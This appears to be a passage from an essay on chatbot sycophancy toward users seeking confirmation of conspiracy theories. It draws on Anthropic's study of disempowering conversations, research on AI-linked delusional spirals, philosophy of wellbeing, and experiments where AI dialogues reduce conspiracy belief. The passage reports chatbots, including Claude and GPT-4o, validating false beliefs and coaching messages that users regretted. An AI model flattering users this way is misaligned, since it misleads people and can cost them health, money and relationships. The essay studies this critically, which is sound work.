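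Anthropic stresses that these users weren't passive victims of manipulation. They asked for the replies they got, and Claude went along with them, so it is unsurprising that they approved.

### Approval and regret

Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers say this pattern was consistent across subject areas, which matters because the overall average includes users annoyed about broken code and could be a misleading benchmark.

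Some conversations also showed signs that the harm had actually happened. In these, users who had visibly adopted false beliefs still approved more often than average, but users who had acted against their own values on the AI's advice approved much less often. In one group of about 50 such cases from the December conversations, people had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had written or coached. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

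A second group, also of about 50, had come to believe conspiracy theories and other distorted ideas that the AI had validated. Some thought the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, and some that a dead person was alive and stalking them. They told Claude "you've opened my eyes" and appeared to act on what they believed, by cancelling subscriptions, sending confrontational messages or ending relationships. Some lost money or got into legal trouble. Most of them expressed continued belief, and few expressed regret. (These 50 are one illustrative group. Signs of adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of all the conversations, or about 700 in the sample.)

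An obvious explanation for the difference is that a bad message to a former partner has a visible result, perhaps within the hour, while a false belief looks the same as a true one to the person who holds it. The Moon-landing user could believe her theory for the rest of her life without ever having reason to regret that the chatbot confirmed it. Her approval would be sincere and lasting, but we couldn't use it to judge whether the chatbot had informed or misled her.

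However, the ratings are weak evidence for this explanation, because the grading criteria partly create the contrast. Expressing regret was one sign that a user had acted against their own values, so those conversations were likely to have low ratings. Writing "You've opened my eyes" was a sign that a user had adopted a false belief, and people who write that are likely to press thumbs-up. The result for reality distortion potential is less affected, because that grade depends mainly on what the AI did.

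The data also cover only single conversations, so someone who realised her mistake three weeks later and never came back looks the same as someone who still believes. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a correction. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The model's grading is imprecise because, although over 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's, one level is a wide margin on a four-level scale. The written summaries of each group didn't always match the conversations they described.

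Since companies can train chatbots on ratings, Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering replies as users did. They used one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies. Picking the highest-scoring answer from up to 32 candidates did not make disempowering replies much more or less common. Raw thumbs-up data would have suggested a larger increase. However, training on scores that neither favour nor penalise these replies does nothing to remove them.

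### Conspiracy belief and delusion

The "severe" grade can cover a conversation with someone who thinks a dead relative is stalking her or with someone who thinks NASA faked the Moon landing, though the two are in different situations. Psychiatrists would call the first belief a delusion. The American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence" (quoted in Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*).

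By that definition, many people who believe conspiracy theories aren't deluded. Costello and colleagues' participants changed their ratings by about 12 points in a single conversation, and a belief that responds to argument like that isn't fixed. But those participants started out undecided. A firm believer is harder to classify, because plenty of healthy people cling to a belief against good evidence. One clue is that a persecutory delusion is usually about the person herself and shared by hardly anyone around her, whereas the Moon-landing theory is about NASA and shared by many other people. Moore and colleagues add that delusions vary in how much distress they cause and how far they shape behaviour.

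So suspecting a cover-up, or being wrong, doesn't by itself make the vaccine user deluded. It would be more worrying if she came to think the clinic had singled her out and that every reassurance from her doctor was part of the plan. Over a long conversation with a chatbot, the first kind of message might turn into the second, as in the persecution cases.

Dupré's widely read news story from March 2026, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, is based on a paper by Moore and colleagues. The study covers 391,562 messages, but they come from only 19 people, all of whom reported psychological harm or had relatives who did. One of the 19 died by suicide. Moore and colleagues prefer the term "AI delusions" to "AI psychosis" because psychosis also involves symptoms such as hallucinations and they had no diagnoses for the participants. Nine participants had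 developed pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine had discussed whether the AI was sentient. Only three felt that someone was watching them.

Sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages to these people. This doesn't show that sycophancy caused the delusions, because the researchers had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. The percentage is also approximate, since an AI model labelled the messages and its labels matched those of human readers only moderately well. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested more recent chatbots on conversation histories from 18 people who had been through such episodes, and they still behaved in ways linked to delusional spirals.

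Evidence from these cases doesn't apply directly to ordinary conspiracy belief. Someone in a delusional episode may be unable to judge what the chatbot is doing, so her approval counts for very little. The Moon-landing user can judge this well if she knows how readily the chatbot agrees.

### People who changed their minds

Some people do withdraw their approval later. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine members of an online community for people who had been through such a spiral. They had often started using a chatbot for practical tasks, then drifted into working with it on grand theories. The chatbot validated them strongly and sometimes came to seem like an "intellectual authority". Some had publicised their discoveries or tried to patent them. Others had lost sleep or money, or damaged their relationships.

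*Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), a poster, lists conspiracy theories among the topics and quotes participants looking back on the episodes. "I was just wrong," one said. Another said that the chatbot plays on what a person strives for most, "discovery and visibility and validation". During the episodes, participants had dismissed the worries of their families and others around them. If asked then, they would probably have said they approved of the chatbot, and some would now call that answer a symptom of the problem. But regretting an episode doesn't always lead someone to give up chatbots; one participant refused to stop using them because they were too useful for work.

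Everyone interviewed already saw the episode as harmful, or they wouldn't have been in the community. Peoria Public Radio (2026) describes one such support group, The Human Line, which had around 200 members, including friends and relatives of the people affected. People who still believe are unlikely to join. Sharma and colleagues' data, by contrast, don't capture changes of mind after the conversation ended. Approval can reverse completely, but nobody knows how often it does, and there are no comparable interviews about ordinary conspiracy beliefs.

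### Users who distrust agreement

Other users become suspicious without any crisis. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users had devised their own tests, asking several chatbots the same question or rephrasing it to see whether the answer changed. One, who was using ChatGPT to plan a start-up, gave it deliberately weak business ideas and found that it supported them all. These tests gave users a rough idea of how readily the chatbot agrees when it should disagree.

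Some users who noticed the agreement did not object to it. People dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation and valued it as emotional support, and Noshin and colleagues argue against removing it altogether. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so most of the people posting had already noticed it, and the sample can't be used to estimate how many users never notice.

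The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, surveyed a broader group of more than 2,000 people around the world for *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*. About half of them completed a questionnaire that measures how prone someone is to delusional ideas. Those with higher scores were more likely to use AI to validate beliefs that people around them had dismissed (a correlation of 0.37), to feel patronised by its support (0.39) and to be suspicious of it (0.365).

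CIP concludes that unwavering agreement backfires with the people who seek it most. The data are consistent with this but don't establish it. A correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation between people, and those who sought validation may not be the ones who felt suspicious. People prone to delusional ideas may also be more suspicious in general, and so might have distrusted a chatbot that argued with them just as much.

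In the same survey, 77.4% agreed that AI in general should offer alternative viewpoints or corrective information when users discuss inaccurate topics, yet 37% named "validation and understanding" as a main benefit of using it. These answers don't have to be hypocritical. The vaccine user could sincerely agree that chatbots should correct people who are wrong, and still type "just confirm it" because she doesn't think she is one of them.

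## Whether a false belief harms someone who wants to keep it

A user can like an AI's agreement for years and still be worse off for it. Suppose the theory is false in both versions of the invented case. The chatbot agreed with the user and added a few one-sided reasons, and her confidence rose from 80 to 90. She asked for this, and she doesn't want to give up the belief.

On a preference-based standard, an influence harms a person only if it goes against what that person wants or approves of, so the chatbot doesn't seem to have harmed her. Critics of that standard can argue that the belief harms her instrumentally, through what it leads her to do, or intrinsically, because being wrong is bad for her even if nothing comes of it. The vaccine version involves plenty of instrumental harm, but in the Moon-landing version the critics' case depends almost entirely on whether a false belief can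 be intrinsically harmful.

### What a false belief leads to

If the treatment would have helped, the vaccine user ends up sicker because she stayed home on Thursday. *Is there anything good about conspiracy beliefs?* (Granados Samayoa, Moore and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on beliefs like hers. Parents who believed more strongly in conspiracy theories about vaccines were less likely to vaccinate their children, and Black men who believed more strongly in conspiracy theories about HIV reported using condoms less. A general distrust of medicine could explain both the beliefs and the behaviour. But experimental evidence also shows that reading anti-vaccine conspiracy theories lowers people's intention to vaccinate, which prior distrust can't explain.

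There is less evidence about money and relationships. Sharma and colleagues described some Claude users who lost money or ended relationships after the AI validated their theories. *All you'll feel is doom and gloom* (2025) links conspiracy belief to gloomier views of the economy, though people can feel gloomier without being poorer. Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues (2024), in *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, note that conspiracy belief is associated with stigma and with expecting to be excluded by others.

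The Moon-landing user risks little of this. She may irritate her family. The chatbot's confirmation could also make her slightly more likely to believe other conspiracy theories, since Costello and colleagues found a small spillover between such beliefs. One of those theories might be about a vaccine. If she doesn't come to believe others, the only remaining objection to the chatbot's answer is that her belief about the Moon is false.

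### Theories of what is good for a person

In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) sorts theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire-fulfilment theories and objective-list theories. These mostly lead to the same conclusion about whether a false belief harms the vaccine user, but to different conclusions about the Moon-landing user.

Hedonists such as Jeremy Bentham hold that pleasure is the only thing good for a person in itself, and pain the only thing bad. On their view, the chatbot's answer benefited the Moon-landing user slightly if it pleased her and had no other effect. The vaccine user felt the same brief pleasure, but a longer illness would easily outweigh it.

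The best-known objection comes from Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagines a machine that can give you any experiences you like. You float in a tank while it stimulates your brain, and you think you are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expects most of us to refuse to plug in, because we want to do these things, not just feel as if we were doing them, and because we want contact with a reality that people haven't made up for us. If he is right, how a life feels isn't all that matters. A user with a comfortable false belief is a little like someone in the tank, though only about one subject.

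In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the experience machine case by asking students to imagine that they had been in the machine all along and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real life, roughly half chose to stay. People's reluctance to plug in may therefore come partly from attachment to the life they already have, whether or not it is real. The same attachment could make a believer want to keep her theory simply because she is used to the world it describes.

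On an actual-preference view, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The user wanted the chatbot to say yes, and it did, which counts in favor of its answer. But a woman who is angry with NASA for lying presumably also wants not to be fooled. Whether that preference is satisfied depends on the facts, not on her feelings, so if she is being fooled, she is losing something she wants without noticing. Parfit has an example that limits this argument. You meet a stranger on a train, hope she recovers from her illness, and never hear of her again. If she recovers, your wish has come true, but your own life hardly seems better for it. What NASA did in 1969 may be as remote from the user's life as the stranger's recovery, but whether someone has fooled her is less remote, because it is a fact about her.

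The vaccine user wants to avoid the vaccine and also wants to get well, and she doesn't know that these wants conflict. Under informed-preference views, the answer in such cases depends on what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Richard Brandt (1979), in *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, calls a desire irrational if it would fade once the person had taken in the relevant information repeatedly and vividly. Her wish to stay at home might well fade in this way.

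In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton adds that we should ask what a fully informed person would want for her actual, uninformed self. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who is ill, dehydrated and craving milk, which would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids. This distinction matters here because a user who knew everything about the Moon landing would have no use for a chatbot's answer, but she could still have a view on what it should tell her actual self.

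That advice is obvious for the vaccine user but not for the Moon-landing user. Her informed self would know that the landing was real, but also that the false belief does her almost no harm and that she enjoys it, and might well advise her to keep it. James Griffin (1986) writes in *Well-Being* that he prefers bitter truth to comfortable delusion in important areas of his life, such as whether the people around him really love him. The Moon landing isn't that important to most people's lives.

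Objective-list views most readily count a false belief as a harm. They hold that some things are good or bad for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Parfit gives knowledge as an example of a good thing and being deceived as an example of a bad one. Griffin also treats understanding as part of a good life, although he starts from informed desires. On these views, the Moon-landing user is worse off in one respect even if she is happy, never finds out and would approve if she did.

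How much worse off a false belief makes someone depends on how much of her life rests on it. In *Me and My Life*, Shelly Kagan (1994) imagines a man who dies content, believing that his family loves him and that his business has done well, when neither is true. Many people feel that something has gone badly wrong in that life. But the man was deceived about the things he had built his life on, whereas the user who thinks the Moon landings were faked is wrong about something she mentions at dinner. If she spent ten years writing a book to expose the supposed fraud, her case would be much closer to his, because the work would have failed at its only purpose.

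So the intrinsic harm to her is probably real but small, and it would be greater if the theory played a larger part in her life. This fits fairly well with the framework that Sharma and colleagues use, in which inaccurate beliefs count as a form of disempowerment even in someone who acts entirely on her own values. But they chose that framework partly for the instrumental reason that distorted beliefs can lead people to do things they later regret.

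### Whether conspiracy beliefs bring comfort

Someone defending the chatbot might say the belief is good for the user. Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka (2017), in *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories*, group the motives behind such beliefs into wanting to understand what is going on, to feel safe and in control, and to think well of oneself and one's group. Bortolotti (2021), in *Irrationality, Covid conspiracy theories and imperfect cognitions*, explains how this could work in a pandemic. If villains caused it, the world is less random than it looks, and punishing them might prevent another pandemic.

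A belief may not comfort people even when they want it to. The best way to check is to follow the same people over time, because anxious people might hold more conspiracy beliefs for many reasons. Albath and colleagues used four yearly surveys of 55,269 New Zealanders, who rated how far they agreed that official accounts of major world events often hide the truth. Those who generally agreed more also felt less in control of their lives, had a weaker sense of belonging and meaning, and had lower self-esteem. The researchers also looked at changes within each person. When someone's belief rose above its usual level, their sense of control was slightly lower a year later, while their belonging, meaning and self-esteem didn't change. The drop in control was small even by the standards of this kind of analysis, but it was the opposite of what someone seeking comfort from the belief would hope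 for.

In *Do stress, depression, and anxiety lead to beliefs in conspiracy theories?*, Fox, Williams and Hill surveyed 970 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand every month for seven months. They found no evidence that believing specific conspiracy theories made people more stressed, depressed or anxious. In one of two earlier studies they describe, which surveyed people every two weeks, rises in conspiracy belief came before rises in anxiety and in the sense of being under threat. There was no such pattern in the other, which surveyed people every four months. So it would be a mistake to assume the user's theory is making her miserable.

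Granados Samayoa and colleagues have the best evidence that such beliefs help. They suspected that earlier researchers had missed a benefit because hardship both draws people to conspiracy theories and makes them unhappy, and because people with a general tendency to believe in conspiracies are often unhappy anyway. Among 441 Americans during the pandemic, belief in two COVID conspiracy theories had no clear relation to stress until the researchers adjusted for financial hardship and that general tendency. Stronger belief was then associated with less stress (a standardised effect of −0.24). Among 712 people in Britain, after the same adjustments, belief in spring 2020 predicted somewhat more contentment that July (0.14), but the effect had nearly disappeared by the following spring (0.03). Belief didn't predict fewer symptoms of anxiety or depression at either point.

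The researchers stress that these studies are correlational. In the American sample, belief in the COVID theories and the general tendency were closely correlated (0.71), so the adjusted result is about rather unusual people who believed these theories more than their general suspicion would predict. One of the two claims in the British data was that COVID was no more dangerous than flu. Believing that gives anyone a reason to be calmer in a pandemic, whether or not they also believe in a conspiracy, but the result was much the same for the other claim alone.

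Still, a short-lived benefit is plausible. *Conspiracy beliefs and perceptual inference in times of political uncertainty* also reports that less distressed people scored slightly higher on conspiracy belief, though it can't show whether the belief or the lower distress came first. Granados Samayoa and colleagues quote a former follower of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, who felt euphoric for about six weeks and then uneasy about the dark world the theory described. Van Prooijen, in *Psychological benefits of believing conspiracy theories* (2022), calls such benefits a form of instant gratification.

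The evidence on belonging is mostly about groups. *Owners of a conspiratorial heart?* cites interviews in which some believers said that conspiracy groups gave them a sense of community. A chatbot that agrees with the user doesn't connect her with other people. The vaccine theory seems especially unlikely to comfort her, since believing it means thinking that the people in charge of her health are hiding something dangerous.

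### Epistemic innocence

Bortolotti claims that an irrational belief can be good for someone's knowledge as well as her mood. She calls such a belief epistemically innocent. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) sets out Bortolotti's two conditions. The belief must bring the person a significant epistemic benefit, and a less irrational belief with the same benefit must be unavailable to her. The benefit is usually indirect. A belief that calms someone may keep her talking to people and interested in the world, so that she goes on learning. One of Bortolotti's examples is the distorted memories of people with dementia.

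A better belief can be unavailable to someone because she can't form it at all, because forming it would cause her serious distress, or because it seems so alien, given everything else she thinks, that she can't take it seriously.

The Moon-landing user probably doesn't qualify. The accurate account is easy to find and not hard to accept, unless she distrusts every official source. The case for the vaccine user is stronger. Giving up her theory could mean facing a treatment she dreads and an illness that is nobody's fault. If the theory is what keeps her from shutting down altogether, it may for now be helping her think. But that assumes a lot, and the theory is also keeping her away from her doctor.

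Even if the user's belief is innocent, a chatbot shouldn't necessarily strengthen it. As Bortolotti says in presenting her 2020 book on the idea, a belief can be innocent without doing more epistemic good than harm. She also thinks we can tolerate such a belief until a better alternative turns up. A chatbot is well placed to offer one, and if it just says yes, it helps keep the user from finding a better belief. Bortolotti expects a more rational belief to have trouble replacing a comforting one unless it meets a similar psychological need, so a list of trial results may not be enough for someone who is frightened.

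### What someone who asks for confirmation wants

Hardly anyone who wants to keep a false belief sees it as false. Bernard Williams argues in *Deciding to Believe* (1973) that beliefs aim at truth. To believe something is to take it as true, so people can't make themselves believe a thing just because it would be pleasant. The Moon-landing user wants to keep her belief because she thinks it is right. She couldn't sensibly say, "NASA staged the landing, but it didn't really happen that way."

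One argument against affirming a conspiracy theory starts from the user's own wishes. She believes the theory and wants confirmation that it is true. A chatbot that agrees on demand can't confirm it, because it would have agreed even if the theory were false, just as a jeweller who calls every ring genuine can't confirm that hers is.

We can quantify the vaccine user's loss even if we accept her view that the theory is 80% likely to be true. Suppose going to the clinic is worth 10 to her if the theory is false and −10 if it is true, and staying at home is worth 0. Going now has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6, so she stays at home.

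Suppose she can first consult a chatbot that agrees with 90% of true theories and 20% of false ones. In 100 situations like hers, the theory is true in 80 and false in 20. The chatbot disagrees in 8 of the true cases and 16 of the false ones. If she goes to the clinic whenever it disagrees, she gains 10 in each of the 16 cases and loses 10 in each of the 8. Her average gain is 0.8 per situation, so by her own reckoning the chatbot is worth consulting.

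Suppose instead that the chatbot agrees with 95% of true theories and 90% of false ones. It disagrees in 4 of the 80 cases where the theory is true and in 2 of the 20 where it is false. Even if it disagrees, she should think the theory is more likely true than false and stay at home. Neither answer should change what she does, so the chatbot's answer is useless to her as advice. The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), that free evidence never lowers the value a person should expect from a decision. Someone who is 80% sure still has to guard against the 20% chance that she is wrong.

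A false belief can be comforting, and a user might accept worse advice in return for that comfort, as some people choose not to learn the result of a genetic test. But people who decline a test result know they are going without information, while a user whose false belief is confirmed thinks she has received some.

#### Users who want something else

Some people who ask an AI to confirm a conspiracy theory are not looking for evidence. Peters, writing about people who call chatbots conscious, shows that the same sentence can express very different attitudes. Some people affirm a claim to show loyalty to a group. His example is the American conservatives who told a survey that Barack Obama was the Antichrist but showed no sign of panic in their daily lives. Others imagine that a claim is true because it makes a conversation more fun, and some adopt it as a working assumption without judging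 it true.

A user who asks a chatbot to confirm a conspiracy theory may know that it would agree with anyone. If she wants company, a sense of being on the right side, or a good story, the argument from the aim of belief doesn't apply to her. One way to tell whether a user is looking for evidence or playing a game would be to ask whether she'd still want the chatbot to agree if she knew it did so automatically, since only someone playing a game would.

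I doubt that most people who type "just confirm it" are only playing, though no one seems to have asked them. Peters draws on psychological research suggesting that people who want to believe something still need to be able to justify it to themselves, so even wishful believers need a confirmation that looks honest. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, some users called the flattering AI "objective", which suggests the same thing.

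*The entertainment value of conspiracy theories* (2021) concludes that people believe conspiracy theories partly because they find them entertaining. If so, a user who starts by enjoying the story that the Moon landing was faked may end up believing more of it. A chatbot can give her most of what she came for by telling it as a story or talking it over with her. It needs to say the theory is true only if she wants it to take her side, as a friend might.

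### Five tests of the same conversation

The table applies five tests to the conversation described at the start of this section, in which the chatbot confirms a false theory and gives a few one-sided reasons.

| Test | Moon landing | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Present satisfaction: is she pleased with the reply? | Yes | Yes |
| Later approval: is she glad of it months later? | Probably, since nothing is likely to change her mind | No if she gets sicker and blames the reply; perhaps yes if she recovers anyway or blames the plot |
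| Informed preference: would she want it if she knew the facts? | No if she wanted evidence; perhaps yes if she wanted fun or company | Almost certainly not |
| Accuracy of belief: is she closer to the truth? | No | No |
| Overall wellbeing: is her life going better? | Slightly better for a hedonist, slightly worse on most objective lists | No on almost any theory, if the treatment would have helped |

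Present satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure and the least useful, because it is the same in both columns. Accuracy is also the same in both, and it doesn't show how much the error matters. Training a chatbot on either measure alone would not reward it for taking more care over the vaccine than over the Moon.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should offer people a chatbot mode built for long-term wellbeing instead of momentary approval. They would count outcomes such as less regret, better relationships and more accurate beliefs, without committing to any one theory of wellbeing. Leaving the theory open is sensible for most purposes, but the outcomes conflict in the Moon-landing case, where the user has an inaccurate belief and no regrets. Anderson and colleagues also suggest using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with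 Life Scale, on which she could score very well.

### Two circularities

A user's later approval seems a fairer test than her immediate approval because she has had time to think, but the chatbot's answer may have caused that later approval. The answer made her surer that NASA staged the moon landing, and someone who is sure of that will naturally be grateful to a chatbot that agreed.

The same goes for correction. If a chatbot had talked her out of the theory, she would now believe that the landing was real and would probably be glad the chatbot had corrected her. She would approve of whichever conversation she'd had, so her approval can't show which one served her better.

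Telling each user how the chatbot worked would help a little in judging her approval of it. The corrected user would learn that it showed her accurate evidence, which gives her no reason to think less of it. The other user would learn that it would have agreed with her whether or not her theory was true. If she still thanks it for confirming her theory, she has misunderstood what it did, but her approval counts for more if she says she just liked the company.

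Informed preference has a different problem, because someone has to decide what the facts are before working out what the vaccine user would want if she knew them. The chatbot will rely on its own view that there is no cover-up, which she rejects. To her, asking what she would want if she were informed sounds like asking what she would want if she agreed with the chatbot.

The people who supply the facts can be wrong or overconfident. In 2021, Bortolotti called the theory that COVID was created in a Wuhan laboratory irrational "as things stand", because the evidence didn't support it. Granados Samayoa and colleagues used agreement that the virus "was developed in a lab in Wuhan" as one sign of conspiracy belief. To check that this was reasonable, they asked 497 people how far believing various claims during the pandemic would imply belief in a COVID conspiracy theory. The laboratory claim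 averaged 5.34 out of 7, higher than the claim that governments had imposed lockdowns deliberately to hurt the economy. Since then, the possibility of a laboratory accident has been seriously disputed, including among American intelligence agencies. An accident would not be a conspiracy, and Bortolotti did qualify the judgment. But a chatbot would have been too confident if it had treated a laboratory origin as simply false when working out what its users would want if informed.

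This doesn't refute informed-preference views. There can be a fact about what the vaccine user would want if she knew the truth, even if she and the chatbot disagree about what the truth is. But their disagreement makes the test hard to apply, and much harder for a new rumour than for the Moon landing, where the evidence is extremely strong.

We can apply part of the test without settling whether the theory is true. A user can keep believing it and still accept that she learns nothing from a chatbot that always agrees. She can also answer the question "If you were wrong about this vaccine, would you want to know before Thursday?" If she says yes, she has stated a preference that automatic agreement would defeat. If she says no and means it, anyone who still thinks she should hear the evidence can't claim to be giving her what she wants, and has to argue from her health or the value of knowing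 the truth.

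## How conversations with AI reduce conspiracy belief

If she says yes, an AI that takes her through the evidence has a fair chance of making her less sure of the theory. In experiments since 2024, debunking dialogues, in which an AI argues against a theory the person has described, have lowered average belief by between 7 and 17 points out of 100, though most participants still thought afterwards that their theory was more likely true than false. A few years ago, many psychologists would have doubted that evidence could lower belief, because they thought people held conspiracy theories to meet psychological needs or to fit in with a group.

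### The procedure

Most of these experiments follow the design in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The Moon-landing user would have been a typical participant, because people in later versions of the experiment had an average initial belief rating of about 81.

Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and explained what had convinced them, such as a documentary or something odd in a photograph. An AI condensed each person's answers into one sentence, for example "NASA staged the Moon landing", and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers included only people who had described an actual conspiracy theory and rated their confidence at 50 or more in their analysis.

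Then she would talk to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. The researchers gave it her sentence, her rating and her reasons, and told it to "very effectively persuade" her out of the theory. If she had written that the flag seems to wave, the AI could start by explaining that a rod held the flag out. After three rounds of conversation, which took 8.4 minutes on average, she would rate the same sentence again.

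A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. The researchers needed this group because they had kept only people with high ratings. Some of those people had probably given a higher rating than they would have on another day, so their second rating would tend to be lower even if nobody had argued with them.

The AI has an advantage over a leaflet because people believe the same theory for different reasons. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues looked at how 112 people defended the Great Replacement, the theory that a hidden group is deliberately replacing white populations. Sixty percent of the participants' claims came from only one person each, so a leaflet that rebutted the most common claims would have missed most of what these people said.

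### The 2024 study and its correction

In the 2024 study, the researchers reported that 2,190 believers took part and that belief fell by about 20% of its starting rating, so someone who started at 80 would end at about 64. They have since corrected the number of participants, but the 20% figure still stands.

In June 2026, *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern to warn readers while it looked into a problem. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers hadn't applied the screening rules as the paper described, and a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public data. The researchers sent *Science* a corrected analysis and said its results matched the original in direction, statistical significance and size.

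That September, Costello, Pennycook and Rand added a correction to their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs* (2024). After proper screening, 748 people remained in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Of these, 2,044 had rated their belief both before and after the conversation. Belief still fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months and spread to theories the conversation hadn't covered.

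The more detailed results published in 2024 come from the uncorrected samples, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers followed up with participants from the first experiment after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant rise in belief. Even if everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

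The first experiment also asked people about 15 well-known conspiracy theories. Average belief in these fell by about 3 points among people who had a debunking dialogue and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Two months later, the dialogue group's average was still about 2.5 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, people who'd had the dialogue said they would be more likely to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory. They weren't significantly less likely to say they would join a protest in support of it, though few had wanted to before the dialogue.

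Costello and colleagues also hired a professional fact-checker to check 128 claims that GPT-4 Turbo made in representative conversations. The fact-checker rated 127 true and one misleading. These claims are a small sample of what the AI wrote, but the result makes it unlikely that the AI persuaded people with invented facts.

The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the basic result in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The original team has also repeated it several times.

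### Why the dialogues work

People might change their minds because of the evidence, because they see an AI as neutral and well informed, or because a patient conversation makes them less defensive. The drop in belief could also come partly from how the researchers measured it. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations in two experiments with 2,193 people, changing one part of the procedure at a time. Participants talked with GPT-4 in the first experiment and GPT-5.2 in the second.

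| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Standard dialogue | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Open about its aim | Told people the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Debate | Presented the conversation as a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| Information only | Told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Short replies | Told the AI to be as brief as it could | 13.8 |
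| Broader statement | Left people's own evidence out of the sentence they rated | 13.3 |
| Early rating | Took the first rating before people explained their evidence | 10.3 |
| No facts | Banned evidence and reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| Standard dialogue | Nothing | 14.6 |
| Single message | Replaced the conversation with one tailored message | 11.8 |
| Unrelated chat | Had the AI discuss something else | 1.4 |

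Only the ban on facts clearly weakened the effect. The AI still had to say the theory was false, but it couldn't use counterevidence, alternative explanations or reasoned argument. It used stories and feelings instead, and in 91% of its first messages it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of September 11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Only 5.7% of people whose belief rating started above 50 ended below 50, compared with 16.5% after the standard dialogue.

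Some of the 3.8-point fall may not have come from the AI, since belief also fell by 1.4 points among people who had an unrelated chat in the second experiment. The instruction removed facts, sources, precision and reasoning together, so the experiment can't show which of these matters most.

More facts didn't always reduce belief further. The short-reply version worked at least as well as the standard dialogue, with about half as many words and a third fewer claims. Across both experiments, belief didn't fall further in conversations with more specific factual claims. It tended to fall further when more of the AI's claims were logical inferences, such as how many people would have had to keep a faked Moon landing secret, and less when more of them were moral or political. These are only correlations, but they suggest that answering someone's actual reasons matters more than giving them more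 information.

A review of other methods reached a similar conclusion. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes a meta-analysis by Stasielowicz, which found that checking a theory's dates, timelines and numbers worked better than encouraging general scepticism. Offering another explanation of the event could also help.

#### Trust and disclosure

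The effect doesn't depend on people trusting AI, though trust helps. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments and found that each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with about two more points of belief change. Among people with low trust, belief still fell by 10.7 points more than in the control group. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the AI's arguments also reduced belief among people who thought they were talking to a human.

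Telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made little measurable difference to how much their belief fell, which matters for whether the method counts as manipulation. But the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points between versions. The best estimate is that disclosure weakened the effect by 1.8 points, with a plausible range from 6.1 points weaker to 2.5 points stronger. The experiment therefore rules out that disclosure eliminated the effect, but disclosure may have weakened it moderately.

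The disclosure was also weaker than it sounds, because the researchers vouched for the AI. People who read that it would try to persuade them also read, in the same paragraph, that it was "neutral and non-judgmental". Someone who thinks a drug company controls the chatbot might react quite differently to the same arguments.

#### One message instead of a conversation

The single message had an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect (plausible range 58% to 101%). A back-and-forth conversation may add something, but most of the change can come from one good reply. That is encouraging in the case of the user who says she doesn't want a debate, because she might still read one reply.

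However, participants had already spent two pages describing their theory and their reasons for believing it, and the AI wrote its message in response. A chatbot told to "just confirm it" would have to guess which argument convinced the user, unless she had explained her reasons earlier in the conversation. Its answer might be closer to a general leaflet than to the tailored message in the experiment.

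### How much a fall of 11 or 15 points changes

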